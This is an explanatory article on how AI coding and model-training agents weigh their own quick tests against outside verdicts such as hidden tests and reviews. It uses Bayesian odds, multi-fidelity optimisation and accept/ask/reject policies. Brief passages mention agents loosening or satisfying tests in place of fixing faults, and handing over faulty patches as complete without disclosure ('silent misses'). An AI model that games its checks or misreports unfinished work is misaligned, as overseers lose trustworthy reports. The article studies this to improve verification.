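# How AI agents weigh cheap tests of their own against costly outside verdicts

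## An agent's own checks and the outside judgement of its work

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a codebase, edit files, run commands and act on the output. Given a bug report, it can produce a patch (a set of code changes) without human help. While it works, the agent can run as many quick checks of its own as its budget allows. Outside judgement is rare and often comes only after the agent has stopped, when a maintainer reviews the patch or a grading program runs tests the agent has never seen. Agents that train machine-learning models are in much the same position, because they can score a model on the data they have but are later judged on data withheld from them. Both kinds of agent have to act on their own checks before the outside judgement arrives, so their success depends heavily on how well those checks predict that judgement.

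Suppose an online shop's product page crashes for some products, and the shop's maintainer passes the bug report to an agent. The agent finds a function that averages customer ratings. A few ratings are stored as text, which breaks the addition. The agent adds a line that converts text to numbers and writes three tests: one with numeric ratings, one with text and one with a mixture. All three pass within seconds. It can now hand over the patch, keep working, or ask the maintainer for a review that will take her half an hour. But the page also crashes for products with no ratings, because the function divides by zero, and none of the tests uses an empty list. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, use an empty-list bug of this kind to explain how a patch can pass its test while the original fault remains.

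The agent's three tests are *own tests*, which are checks the agent writes, picks or runs itself while working. An *outside verdict* is a judgement of the finished work that the agent does not control, such as a human review, a score on a held-out dataset or a run of *hidden tests*, which decide whether the work passes and whose code the agent cannot see. A passing test run is green and a failing one is red. The shop patch is a *false green* because the agent's own tests pass but a competent outside verdict would be a fail. In a *false red*, the agent's test fails although the work is correct, perhaps because the test checks for an average of 4.3 and the shop rounds to half stars. If the agent hands over the faulty patch as complete and nobody mentions the empty list, the result is a *silent miss*. The term comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), whose benchmark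 gives an agent twenty requests in a row on the same codebase without ever telling it which ones it got wrong.

The literature also distinguishes a *proxy*, the quantity that somebody measures and pursues, from the *target*, the quantity they really want. Here the agent's proxy is passing tests, and the target is a page that works for every product. An outside verdict is closer to the target but not identical to it. Hidden tests, too, try only some of the possible inputs, and a reviewer may see little more than a compact list of changed lines. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a run in which the tests pass and a reviewer has the changes open, and points out that nobody may yet know whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. Outside verdicts can also be wrong, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no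 longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents. Researchers still mostly use them to define correctness, so a "correct" patch in a published figure is normally one that passed the hidden tests.

Computing is seldom the main expense of an outside verdict. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running one hidden check in their benchmark costs about a tenth of a cent in computing. That estimate leaves out writing and maintaining the tests and any human review, which would take most of the money and time.

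### Hidden tests in coding benchmarks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set a pattern that later coding benchmarks followed. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. Each of these pull requests contains a fix and the developers' tests for it, and the researchers separated the two. They restored the code to its state before the fix, added the new versions of the test files and recorded which tests passed. Then they applied the developers' fix and reran the tests.

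*Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the fix and passed after it, and they check whether a patch solves the reported problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both times, and they check that a patch has not broken anything that used to work. Jimenez and colleagues discarded every candidate task that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run, and ended with 2,294 tasks. The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

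The agent receives the issue text and the old codebase. Once it submits a patch, the grader applies the patch and the hidden tests to a fresh copy of the code and runs them. Every test in both groups has to pass, and a missing test counts as a failure. Under the same protocol, *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) gives a partial fix, or a fix that breaks something else, the same score as no valid patch.

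How well an agent can anticipate these tests depends a lot on the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an easy case from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the added test checks that the function returns the right expression for that input. An agent that turns the bug report into a test will write nearly the same one. In the shop example, the report mentions only "some products", so the agent has to work out which ones. It can use the project's existing tests as a partial guide to the pass-to-pass group, but for the fail-to-pass group it has to rely on the issue text and its own reading of the code.

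### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning has used a version of this arrangement for decades. Practitioners divide their data into three parts. They fit candidate models to the training data, compare them on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases. The test data must not influence any earlier choice. If somebody tries fifty models on the test data and keeps the best, the test data have become a second validation set, and part of that model's score is luck.

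Competitions on the website Kaggle separate the checks participants make as they work from the final judgement of that work. As Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) describe them, participants repeatedly check their progress against a held-out set that feeds a public ranking, and a separate test set, used only once, determines the final ranking. Agents that do machine-learning research now work under similar rules. In *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on such agents, the validation score guides the search for a better model, and the held-out test score is the true objective. The validation score, like an agent's own test, is a proxy that is easier to obtain than the verdict it stands in for, though a single round of training and evaluation can still take hours.

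The parallel is limited because a validation set is usually a sample from the same source as the test set, while an agent writes its own code tests from its understanding of the task. A correctly computed validation score therefore starts as a fair estimate and becomes less reliable with repeated use, but the code tests can be misleading on the first run. Machine-learning agents can have the same problem, since they write the code that computes the validation score, and *AIRA_2* notes that bugs in such code can inflate it.

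### Stopping, revising and asking

An agent working on a task has to decide when to stop, what to change and when to request an outside verdict. Its own tests affect each decision differently.

The decision to stop should depend on the probability that the patch is correct given that the tests pass. The agent isn't required to run any tests, and Tao and colleagues observe that a patch can reach the official grader without any check aimed at the requested change. In their system, a controller submits the patch as soon as a separately written test passes. They treat that pass as a stopping condition and leave correctness to the official grader.

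An agent decides what to change mostly by reading failed test results, and the fault may lie in the code or in the test. If the agent whose test expects an average of 4.3 removes the shop's rounding to make the test pass, it damages correct code to satisfy a mistaken test. An agent can also loosen a test that had found a real fault. The output of a failed run often shows the input and the line, which narrows the search but doesn't settle whether to edit the code or the test. For this reason, Tao and colleagues forbid their repair agent to change the test, but let it submit a patch that still fails if the test looks incomplete, too specific or incorrect.

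Asking for an outside verdict is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does next. If an agent would submit a patch whatever the maintainer said, the half hour she spends reviewing it is wasted. A verdict is also more useful when it names the failing test, because the agent then has somewhere to start looking for the fault, which "Verification failed" doesn't provide. In many benchmarks, the agent can't ask for a verdict and receives none until the work is over.

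### What a green result is worth

All of these decisions turn on how far a test result should shift the agent's estimate that its patch is correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after green = odds before × P(green | correct) ÷ P(green | wrong)

P(green | correct) is the share of correct patches that pass the agent's tests, and P(green | wrong) is the share of wrong patches that pass them. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patches are correct, and that 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so a pass raises the odds that a patch is correct from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If 80% of wrong patches pass instead, the ratio drops to 1.125 and the probability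 to about 53%, barely above the 50% before the test ran.

| | Discriminating test | Undiscriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that go green | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong patches that go green | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Likelihood ratio of green | 3 | 1.125 |
| Correct patches among the green | 90 of 120 (75%) | 90 of 170 (53%) |
| Wrong patches among the red | 70 of 80 (88%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

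The bottom row shows that, with the undiscriminating test, a third of red results fall on correct code, so an agent that edits its code after every red result will often try to fix code that already works.

Readers can easily confuse the share of wrong patches that go green (30% in the left column) with the share of green patches that are wrong (25%). Only the second depends on how good the agent was to begin with. If an agent whose patches are correct 80% of the time uses the undiscriminating test, 82% of its green patches are correct. The test added only two points, though the 82% alone would make it look trustworthy. A high success rate among green patches is therefore weak evidence for the tests unless the success rate without them is also available.

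Tao and colleagues collect both necessary inputs when they train a model to write tests. They run each test on patches that the official grader has labelled, and record the share of correct patches that pass and the share of wrong ones that fail. Many studies report only a difference in pass rates. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, define an "evaluation gap" as the probability that a program passes the tests its builder can see, minus the probability that it passes the hidden ones. For the agent's own tests in the left column, the gap is 60% − 50% = 10 points. It equals the false greens (15% of all patches) minus the false reds (5%), so it can be zero even when both kinds of error are common.

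### Errors that the code and its test share

Undiscriminating tests are a realistic worry because one misreading of the task can shape both the code and its tests. Sion and April describe a builder that interprets the specification and derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and tests can agree perfectly with each other while both depart from the specification. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two things that should check each other fail on the same inputs because they have a common origin. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) uses "error propagation" for a closely related process, in which a language model writes faulty code and then copies the fault into its tests.

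More tests of the same kind do little to help. Three tests with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise a 50% probability that the patch is correct to 96%, if a wrong patch's chance of passing each test were independent of its passing the others. But in the shop, all three tests omit the empty list. A patch that mishandles the empty list passes the second and third tests as surely as the first, so those extra passes provide almost no evidence about that fault.

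Running a new test on the old code first is a sensible precaution, since a test that passes before the fix cannot have detected the bug. But this precaution does not catch the shared error. The shop agent's test with text ratings would fail on the old code and pass on the new, yet it would not check products without ratings. Tao and colleagues admit a test only if it fails on the old code, and they warn that even then its expectation may be incorrect or unrelated to the issue.

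A second agent can write the tests instead. Sion and April argue that this weakens the link only if the second agent does not pick up the original interpretation from the first agent's code, notes or tests. They add that even then, two copies of one model may tend to make some of the same mistakes. Tao and colleagues use "independent" to mean only that the test writer works without seeing the patch and that the repairing agent cannot edit the test. Both agents may still misunderstand the issue in the same way.

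A test suite can be incomplete even when the builder has understood the specification. Sion and April describe a builder that implements the specification correctly but tests only the behaviour it had in mind. The rest works but is untested, so a later change can break it while every test still passes.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use stated assumptions about costs and errors to derive how much a cheap signal is worth and when an accurate one justifies its cost. Evidence is needed to tell whether real agents and tests meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments vary one thing, such as who writes the tests or whether the agent receives a verdict, and hold the rest fixed. They can establish cause and effect for the models and tasks studied.

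Measured search runs record a validation score and a held-out score for many candidates during a long search. They can show the two scores diverging, but often not why. Recorded agent sessions show what agents do after tests pass or fail in ordinary work. They are poor evidence on whether testing helps, because hard tasks may lead to both more testing and more failures. Audits, in which experts examine the hidden tests themselves, show how often the outside verdict is mistaken, but their samples may not be representative. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI picked problems that one of its models often failed, and faulty tests are likely to be over-represented among such problems.

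## Theory of when to pay for an accurate evaluation

Multi-fidelity optimisation is the search for the best of many options when the searcher can score each one either roughly, using few resources, or accurately, using more. *Fidelity* means how closely an evaluation approximates the most accurate one available. Suppose an agent can train a model design on a tenth of the data in six minutes, or on all of it in an hour. In ten hours, it could get ten accurate scores, a hundred rough ones or some mixture, so it has to decide which designs to train on all the data.

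A rough score is usually biased as well as noisy. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, give the example of choosing the smoothing width for a density estimate, a smooth curve that shows how data are distributed. The width that scores best on 300 data points is not the one that scores best on 3,000. Repeating the test on samples of 300 would average away the noise but leave this difference. The two score curves are still similar enough that the searcher can use the small dataset to rule out bad widths and test only the promising range on the large one.

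### Learning how the rough score errs

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, studied simulators that can run at different levels of sophistication, with two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. They wanted to predict the output of the expensive version from a few runs of it and many runs of the cheap one. Their model has a simple form:

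accurate score = ρ × rough score + δ

Here ρ is a scale factor and δ is a discrepancy that can differ between options. Suppose three designs have rough scores of 60, 70 and 80, and full training gives 67, 75 and 83. Then ρ = 0.8 and δ = 19 fit all three exactly, and the model predicts 79 for a fourth design with a rough score of 75. The rough scores were 3 to 7 points too low, but the error is regular, so it does little harm once the searcher has learned it.

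Real discrepancies are seldom constant, so Kennedy and O'Hagan use Gaussian processes, statistical models that give every untried option a predicted value and a margin of uncertainty. The margin widens with distance from the options already tried. The method works only if similar options tend to have similar scores. Learning δ also requires some accurate scores, and each one mainly improves predictions for options similar to the one it came from.

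### One round of MF-GP-UCB

Choosing what to evaluate next requires a selection method as well as a model that predicts scores. Kandasamy and colleagues propose one called MF-GP-UCB (multi-fidelity Gaussian process upper confidence bound). It extends GP-UCB, an older method that uses only accurate evaluations and always tries the option with the highest plausible score. An option's plausible score can be high because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

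In place of a learned discrepancy, Kandasamy and colleagues assume a cap, ζ, on the error of the rough score. For no option may the rough and accurate scores differ by more than ζ. Each round then has four steps:

1. For every option, add the rough prediction, its margin and ζ. The sum is a ceiling on the accurate score. The accurate prediction plus its own margin gives another ceiling.
2. Keep the lower of the two ceilings.
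3. Pick the option whose remaining ceiling is highest.
4. If the margin on that option's rough score is still at or above a threshold, γ, evaluate it roughly. Otherwise, pay for the accurate evaluation.

The table shows a round with invented accuracy scores out of 100, a cap of 5 points and a threshold of 2. Designs A and B have no accurate score yet, so their accurate ceiling is 100. For simplicity, a result for one design does not change the predictions for the others.

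| Design | Rough score | Ceiling from rough score | Ceiling from accurate score | Ceiling kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 ± 1 | 86 | 100 | 86 |
| B | 78 ± 4 | 87 | 100 | 87 |
| C | 82 ± 1 | 88 | 82 (from 81 ± 1) | 82 |

B has the highest ceiling, although its rough score is the lowest. Its margin of 4 is above the threshold, so it gets another rough evaluation. Suppose the result moves B's rough score to 77 ± 1 and its ceiling to 83. A now has the highest ceiling, 86, and its margin of 1 is below the threshold, so A gets the accurate evaluation. If that gives 85 ± 1, A scores at least 84 and B can reach only 83. The search has ruled out B without an accurate evaluation, and it has found that A is better than C, which had the best rough score.

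The threshold prevents the search from spending its whole budget on rough evaluations. However many rough evaluations A gets, its accurate score remains uncertain by at least 5 points in either direction.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Researchers measure such methods by *simple regret*, the difference between the accurate score of the best option and that of the best option the search has evaluated accurately. A search that has made no accurate evaluation has infinite regret, however many rough ones it has made. For two fidelities, Kandasamy and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after a sufficiently large budget,

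regret ≲ √(Ψ(G) ÷ n)

The symbol ≲ means "at most, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors", and n is the number of accurate evaluations the whole budget would cover. G is the set of options that the rough score cannot rule out. Ψ(G) is the most that n accurate evaluations inside G could reveal about the scores there, and it grows roughly in proportion to the size of G. GP-UCB has the same bound, but with the full set of options in place of G. If G makes up 4% of the options, the bound is a fifth as large as GP-UCB's, and GP-UCB would need about 25 times the budget to get the same bound.

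G contains every option whose rough score is within ζ + 3γ of the best accurate score. In the example, if the best accurate score is 85, G includes designs with a rough score of at least 85 − 5 − 6 = 74. With a cap of 15 points instead of 5, it would include every design with a rough score of at least 64. As the rough score becomes less accurate, G grows towards the full set and the advantage disappears. Kandasamy and colleagues show that even then the guarantee is no worse than GP-UCB's, up to constant factors, once the search has spent enough to get past its early rough evaluations.

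The proof assumes that the cap ζ is known, which they concede is rarely true in practice. Their software starts with a cap of 1% of the range of the first scores. When an accurate score differs from the rough prediction by more than the cap, the software runs the rough evaluation on the same option, and if the violation is real, it sets the cap to twice the size of the violation. It can therefore correct a cap that is too small only by evaluating some options both ways.

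In their experiments, they also tried searching with the rough score alone and then evaluating the best finds accurately, in order. Regret often hardly fell once the accurate evaluations began, because the search had stayed near the point with the highest rough score. In another test, they made the rough score the exact negative of the accurate one. MF-GP-UCB did worse than methods that used only the accurate score, but it eventually reached low regret. Kennedy and O'Hagan's model could have predicted the accurate score perfectly from this rough one, with ρ = −1. MF-GP-UCB also did no better than GP-UCB when a rough evaluation used half as much of the budget as an accurate one.

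### Continuous fidelities and information per unit of cost

A single cap describes error crudely, since a rough score may be excellent for some options and poor for others. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2017) replaced the cap in *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation with Continuous Approximations*. Their method, BOCA, also allows any number of fidelities between the one that needs the least computation and the best. A searcher tuning a classifier can vary both the number of training examples, N, and the number of training iterations, T. If the computation needed grows as N²T, halving both cuts it to an eighth.

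BOCA treats the score as one smooth function of the option and the fidelity together, so a result at any fidelity informs predictions at all the others. It uses the assumed smoothness to compute an *information gap*, which measures how much a cheaper evaluation leaves unknown about the full one. The gap is roughly the distance from full fidelity divided by the distance over which scores stay similar. After picking an option as GP-UCB would, BOCA evaluates it at the cheapest fidelity below the full one where the score is still uncertain enough to be worth measuring. The required uncertainty rises with both the cost and the information gap. If no fidelity qualifies, BOCA runs the full evaluation. It also excludes fidelities very close to the full one, since the search could otherwise keep running evaluations that cost nearly as much as the full one without ever making a full evaluation.

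The resulting regret bound again depends on a small set of good options, and the set grows as scores become less smooth across fidelities. Kandasamy and colleagues found that BOCA beat the alternatives on all but one of the standard test functions they tried, and MF-GP-UCB did better on that one. MF-GP-UCB did worse with ten fidelity levels than with three because it models each level separately.

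Song, Chen and Yue (2018), in *A General Framework for Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, object to choosing the option first and the fidelity second. A rough score that differs from the accurate one by a constant is just as useful for finding the best option, yet they argue that BOCA would probably concentrate on full evaluations. Their own method, MF-MI-Greedy, chooses option and fidelity together, based on how much information each evaluation provides about the accurate scores per unit of cost. It stops making rough evaluations when an accurate one offers more information per unit of cost, when the rough ones have yielded too little information for their cost, or when the remaining budget is only enough for an accurate evaluation.

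They also charge for rough evaluations explicitly. An *episode* is a run of rough evaluations that ends with one accurate evaluation, and its regret is

episode regret = (cost of episode ÷ cost of one accurate evaluation) × best possible score − score obtained

Suppose an accurate evaluation uses 10 units of budget, the best possible score is 85, and an episode has three rough evaluations at 1 unit each before an accurate score of 84. The episode uses 13 units, or 1.3 times the budget for one accurate evaluation, so its regret is 1.3 × 85 − 84 = 26.5. Without the rough evaluations, the regret would have been 1. They add the other 25.5, which is made up only if they lead to better accurate scores. Song and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, average regret per unit of budget falls towards zero as the budget grows.

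Their experiments also exposed a weakness in the cost figures. In an astrophysics problem from the BOCA paper, the stated cost was the number of data points multiplied by the fineness of a numerical grid. They found that the coarsest grid in use was already fine enough, so most of the stated cost of the top fidelity came from unnecessary grid detail. When they counted only data points, MF-GP-UCB did much worse than before, while MF-MI-Greedy still performed well.

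### The fused Gaussian-process bandit

Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026), in *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, use Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation and add a regret guarantee. They let ρ vary linearly with the option's features and estimate it together with the discrepancy. The upper bound on an option's accurate score therefore allows for errors in the rough prediction, the estimate of ρ and the predicted discrepancy. As in MF-GP-UCB, their algorithm picks the option with the highest upper bound and evaluates it roughly if the rough score is still too uncertain. At the end, it recommends the accurately evaluated option with the highest lower bound, which reduces the risk of choosing one that scored well by luck.

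On two artificial test functions, averaged over 20 runs, the fused method quickly reached near-zero regret in two dimensions. In four dimensions its regret stayed higher, but was still lower than the other methods' for most budgets. Raising the cost of a rough evaluation from 1 to 25, against 50 for an accurate one, removed most of the fused method's advantage over GP-UCB.

Rough scores were less helpful overall in a manufacturing example, in which Lu and colleagues used measurements from a 0.8-metre superconducting tape. The rough signal was the temperature of the material under the superconductor, which sensors record during production. The accurate one was the current the tape could carry without resistance, which cost ten times as much to measure. GP-UCB, which ignored temperature, led early on. The fused method overtook it and had the best average result at the largest budget, but GP-UCB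 came second, ahead of both MF-GP-UCB and a third multi-fidelity method. Lu and colleagues suggest that a uniform cap on the rough signal's error made MF-GP-UCB too cautious where temperature tracked current closely. Using a cheap signal can therefore give worse results than ignoring it if the method models the signal's error wrongly.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving does not use a model of the error. *HyperMC* (2026) describes a searcher that gives every candidate the same small budget, keeps the best fraction and repeats with a larger budget. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 81 candidates in which a third survive each round.

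| Round | Candidates | Training for each | Total for the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | r | 81r |
| 2 | 27 | 3r | 81r |
| 3 | 9 | 9r | 81r |
| 4 | 3 | 27r | 81r |
| All rounds | | | 324r |

The total equals 12 full training runs of 27r, whereas training all 81 candidates fully would take 81. The rough scores can be far from the accurate ones without causing any loss, as long as the best candidate always ranks in the top third. But a slow starter that would have won with full training drops out in the first round, and nothing later in the procedure reveals the mistake.

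Hyperband runs successive halving several times, starting many candidates on tiny budgets in some runs and a few candidates on large budgets in others. The searcher then doesn't have to know in advance how early a rough score becomes trustworthy, but has to run several schedules instead of one.

### Staged evaluation in program search

Similar schemes are now used in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search for reinforcement-learning algorithms with three levels of evaluation. The first is 50,000 training steps with one random seed, the second 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the third a million steps with three seeds, at 4 to 10 GPU-hours per candidate. To reach the second level, a new program has to compare well with the current leader's first-level results, so the comparison doesn't mix scores from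 different levels. The best program of each round also advances while quota remains, even if it misses that standard. At the end, the five programs with the best second-level scores go through the third level, and the best there wins. The system also reloads the winner and compares it with the starting program, in case the new code had silently fallen back to the old.

Staged evaluation can save a lot of computing. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) concerns rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory of earlier text. About 12% of the generated programs survived its staged evaluation, which reduced computing by an estimated factor of about eight. A 12% survival rate implies roughly that saving if early rejections use almost no computing. The estimate doesn't show how many good programs were among the other 88%.

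Fixed stages can also stop too early or too late for a given pair of candidates. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared successive halving with *racing*, which drops a candidate only when a statistical test indicates that it is worse than its competitors. It added both methods to three systems that use language models to design optimisation algorithms. At equal budgets, both gave more consistent search efficiency and held-out performance than any fixed number of evaluations per candidate. Telling the language model that its feedback came from a partial evaluation did not consistently help.

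*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how to allocate evaluations. A scaffold is the program that coordinates an agent's calls to a language model and its use of tools. In each search run, a language model proposed 80 scaffolds, one after another, and 300 tasks were available to score them. Scoring every scaffold on every task therefore took 24,000 task runs. The researchers ran each combination of four benchmarks and two search systems three times, and kept separate tasks to test the scaffold finally selected.

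They first asked how much feedback the search itself needs. On two of the benchmarks, candidates improved little when the search received no scores. With scores on a random subset of the tasks, the search produced candidates close in quality to those from full evaluation. The final choice among candidates was more sensitive to the amount of feedback. Adding successive halving at the end helped a great deal after a search without feedback, less consistently after partial scores, and hardly at all after full evaluation.

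Luo and colleagues then replayed the fully evaluated runs with the same candidates but revealed only some of the scores. The first ten candidates kept all 300 results, and each later one had 60. The replays varied which 60 tasks counted and how the scores were computed. "Informative" tasks are tasks that some candidates pass and others fail. "Close pairs" are candidates whose full scores differ by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average full score lost by ranking the ten best candidates so far on partial results.

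| Tasks for each candidate | Score | Close pairs in the right order | Loss in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same informative tasks | Adjusted by a model | 73.2% | 0.0043 |
| Same informative tasks | Plain average | 69.8% | 0.0102 |
| Different informative tasks | Adjusted by a model | 67.4% | 0.0056 |
| Same random tasks | Adjusted by a model | 64.9% | 0.0071 |
| Different random tasks | Adjusted by a model | 62.6% | 0.0078 |

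Giving every candidate the same tasks helps because related programs tend to pass and fail together. The variance of the difference between two average scores on k shared tasks is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × covariance) ÷ k

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two programs' results on a single task. With different random tasks, the covariance term vanishes. Suppose two programs each pass half the tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.8. On 60 shared tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, and on separate sets of 60 it is about 9.

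The plain average and the adjusted score ranked candidates about equally well overall, with rank correlations of 0.865 and 0.862, but the plain average's loss in the top ten was more than twice as large. Early candidates had scores on all 300 tasks and later ones only on the informative tasks, so their plain averages were on different scales. The adjustment estimates what each later candidate would have scored on the full set.

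Their method, EvalAlloc, follows from these results. It evaluates the first few candidates fully and uses them to choose a core of informative tasks and to fit the adjustment model, whose task parameters then stay fixed for the rest of the search. Each later candidate runs on 60 tasks, most of them from the core. With ten fully evaluated candidates, as in the replays, the search would take at most 3,000 + 70 × 60 = 7,200 task runs. EvalAlloc then chooses the winner by successive halving, reusing all earlier results. In total, it used about half as many task runs as full evaluation and had a higher average test score in most settings. Three runs per setting are too few to conclude that evaluating less improves the result, but they do make it doubtful that full evaluation was worth twice as many task runs.

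### How well the theory fits agents

Agents that train models nearly meet the theory's conditions. Training on less data or for fewer steps gives a rough score whose relation to the full score is fairly stable, and the agent can run enough full evaluations to learn that relation. But the highest-fidelity evaluation in these searches is still one that the searcher runs and selects on. In EvalAlloc, the 300 search tasks are the searcher's own test, and the score on the separate test tasks is the outside verdict. The theory therefore helps an agent divide its budget among its own checks, but it doesn't establish how well the best check predicts the outside verdict, and selecting hard on that check can make it a worse predictor.

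MF-GP-UCB's cap on error doesn't work for a coding agent's pass-or-fail tests. If wrong work scores 0 and correct work scores 1, a single possible false green means the rough score can be off by 1, the whole range. Every ceiling from the agent's tests is then at least 1, so the tests can't rule anything out. A model of average error, such as the likelihood ratio for a green result, works better because it allows for tests that are sometimes wrong. Gaussian processes also fit patches poorly, since changing one character can break a working patch.

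The agent also writes its own rough score and can rewrite it halfway through the search. Kennedy and O'Hagan could learn a discrepancy because their fast simulator stayed the same. If an agent replaces its tests after ten patches, whatever it learned about the old tests' errors may not apply to the new ones. Lu and colleagues leave a version of this problem to future work, namely rough evaluators that change over time, such as self-improving language models. An agent can run its earlier patches on the new tests, which usually takes little compute. This makes the patches comparable, as under EvalAlloc's fixed core, but the agent still doesn't know how often the new tests are wrong.

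An agent needs outside verdicts to estimate the discrepancy between them and its own tests, and it needs more than it usually sees. If a reviewer checks ten patches that passed the agent's tests and finds all ten correct, as many as 26% of such patches could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. After thirty correct patches in a row, the figure is about 10%. Under MF-GP-UCB's definition, an agent's regret is infinite until it receives its first verdict, however much it tests. A developer could pool results from earlier tasks to estimate an average error rate, much as Tao and colleagues do with labelled patches when they train a test writer. That average would be a reasonable starting estimate, but it wouldn't give the discrepancy for the patch at hand.

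Successive halving can work with less accurate tests, since it needs only a roughly correct ranking. An agent with several candidate patches can run the same tests on all of them, drop the clear failures and save any outside review for the close finalists. This works when the candidates differ in the faults that matter. If every patch for the shop's product page crashes on an empty list of ratings, no way of dividing the budget will expose the crash unless one of the evaluations includes an empty list.

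## Theory of when to accept a cheap check and when to ask

Multi-fidelity methods divide a budget among many candidates. An agent that has finished one patch and run its tests faces the narrower decision of whether to hand the patch over, discard it, or get an outside verdict first. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when each choice is best. It calls a score that is easy to get but fallible *weak verification*. Examples are a second language model's opinion of an answer and the agreement among several attempts at it. *Strong verification* is the judgement that defines what is correct but takes more effort to get, such as a person checking the answer line by line.

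### Accept, reject or ask

In their setting, a language model produces responses one after another, and a weak verifier gives each response a score W between 0 and 1. A policy then uses the score to choose an action. It can accept the response without asking the strong verifier, reject it without asking, or ask and follow the verdict. Three quantities measure how well a policy does:

- The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong responses that it accepts without asking.
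- The *false-reject rate* is the share of correct responses that it rejects without asking.
- The *asking rate* is the share of all responses that it sends to the strong verifier.

Kiyani and colleagues combine them into a single cost:

cost = asking rate + λ₁ × false-accept rate + λ₂ × false-reject rate

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ express how bad each kind of error is compared with asking. To find the best policy, they first assume that the weak score is calibrated, so that 80% of the responses with a score of 0.8 are correct. The total cost then splits into contributions from individual responses. Asking about a response costs 1. Accepting one with score W is a mistake with probability 1 − W. Because the false-accept rate is a share of the wrong responses only, a single mistake weighs more when wrong responses are rare. Its weight is λ₁ ÷ α₀, where α₀ is the share of all responses that are wrong.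 With α₁ as the share that are correct, the expected costs are:

- Ask: 1
- Accept: (λ₁ ÷ α₀) × (1 − W)
- Reject: (λ₂ ÷ α₁) × W

The best policy takes the action with the lowest loss at each score. The loss from accepting falls as the score rises, and the loss from rejecting falls as the score drops, so asking can only be best in the middle. Asking has a loss of 1, so the policy switches actions at the scores where rejecting or accepting also has a loss of 1. It rejects below α₁ ÷ λ₂, accepts above 1 − α₀ ÷ λ₁, and asks in between.

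If half of all responses are wrong, with λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 2, then a wrong acceptance carries a penalty of 8 and a wrong rejection a penalty of 4. The policy therefore rejects below 0.25 and accepts above 0.875.

| Score W | Cost of accepting, 8(1 − W) | Cost of rejecting, 4W | Cost of asking | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1 | Ask |
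| 0.95 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1 | Accept |

In the shop example, where the maintainer's review takes half an hour, these weights mean that handing over a faulty patch wastes four hours and discarding a good one wastes two. The agent should hand the patch over without a review only if the chance of a fault is below one in eight, and discard it without one only if that chance is above three in four. If each kind of mistake wasted only as much time as 1.5 reviews, the better choice between accepting and rejecting would waste at most 0.75 of a review's time on average, so the agent should never ask.

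### Calibration and sharpness

A calibrated score can still be useless. Kiyani and colleagues give the example of a verifier that assigns every response the same score, equal to the overall share of correct responses. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help tell one response from another. A useful verifier is also *sharp*, meaning its scores are often close to 0 or 1.

Three pass-or-fail tests illustrate the difference. Each is run on a hundred correct patches and a hundred wrong ones, with the same costs as before, and each passes 90% of the correct patches. All three tests are calibrated if a patch's score is the share of correct patches among those with the same test result.

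| Wrong patches that go green | Correct among the green | Correct among the red | Best policy | Its cost per patch | Cost of accepting every green and rejecting every red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% | Always ask | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% | Ask after green, reject after red | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | Accept after green, reject after red | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The test in the middle row is worth running only because its red results make some reviews unnecessary. Its green results are too weak as evidence to justify skipping a review. An agent that accepted every green patch would incur a loss of 1.4 per patch, more than an agent that ran no tests and asked for a review every time.

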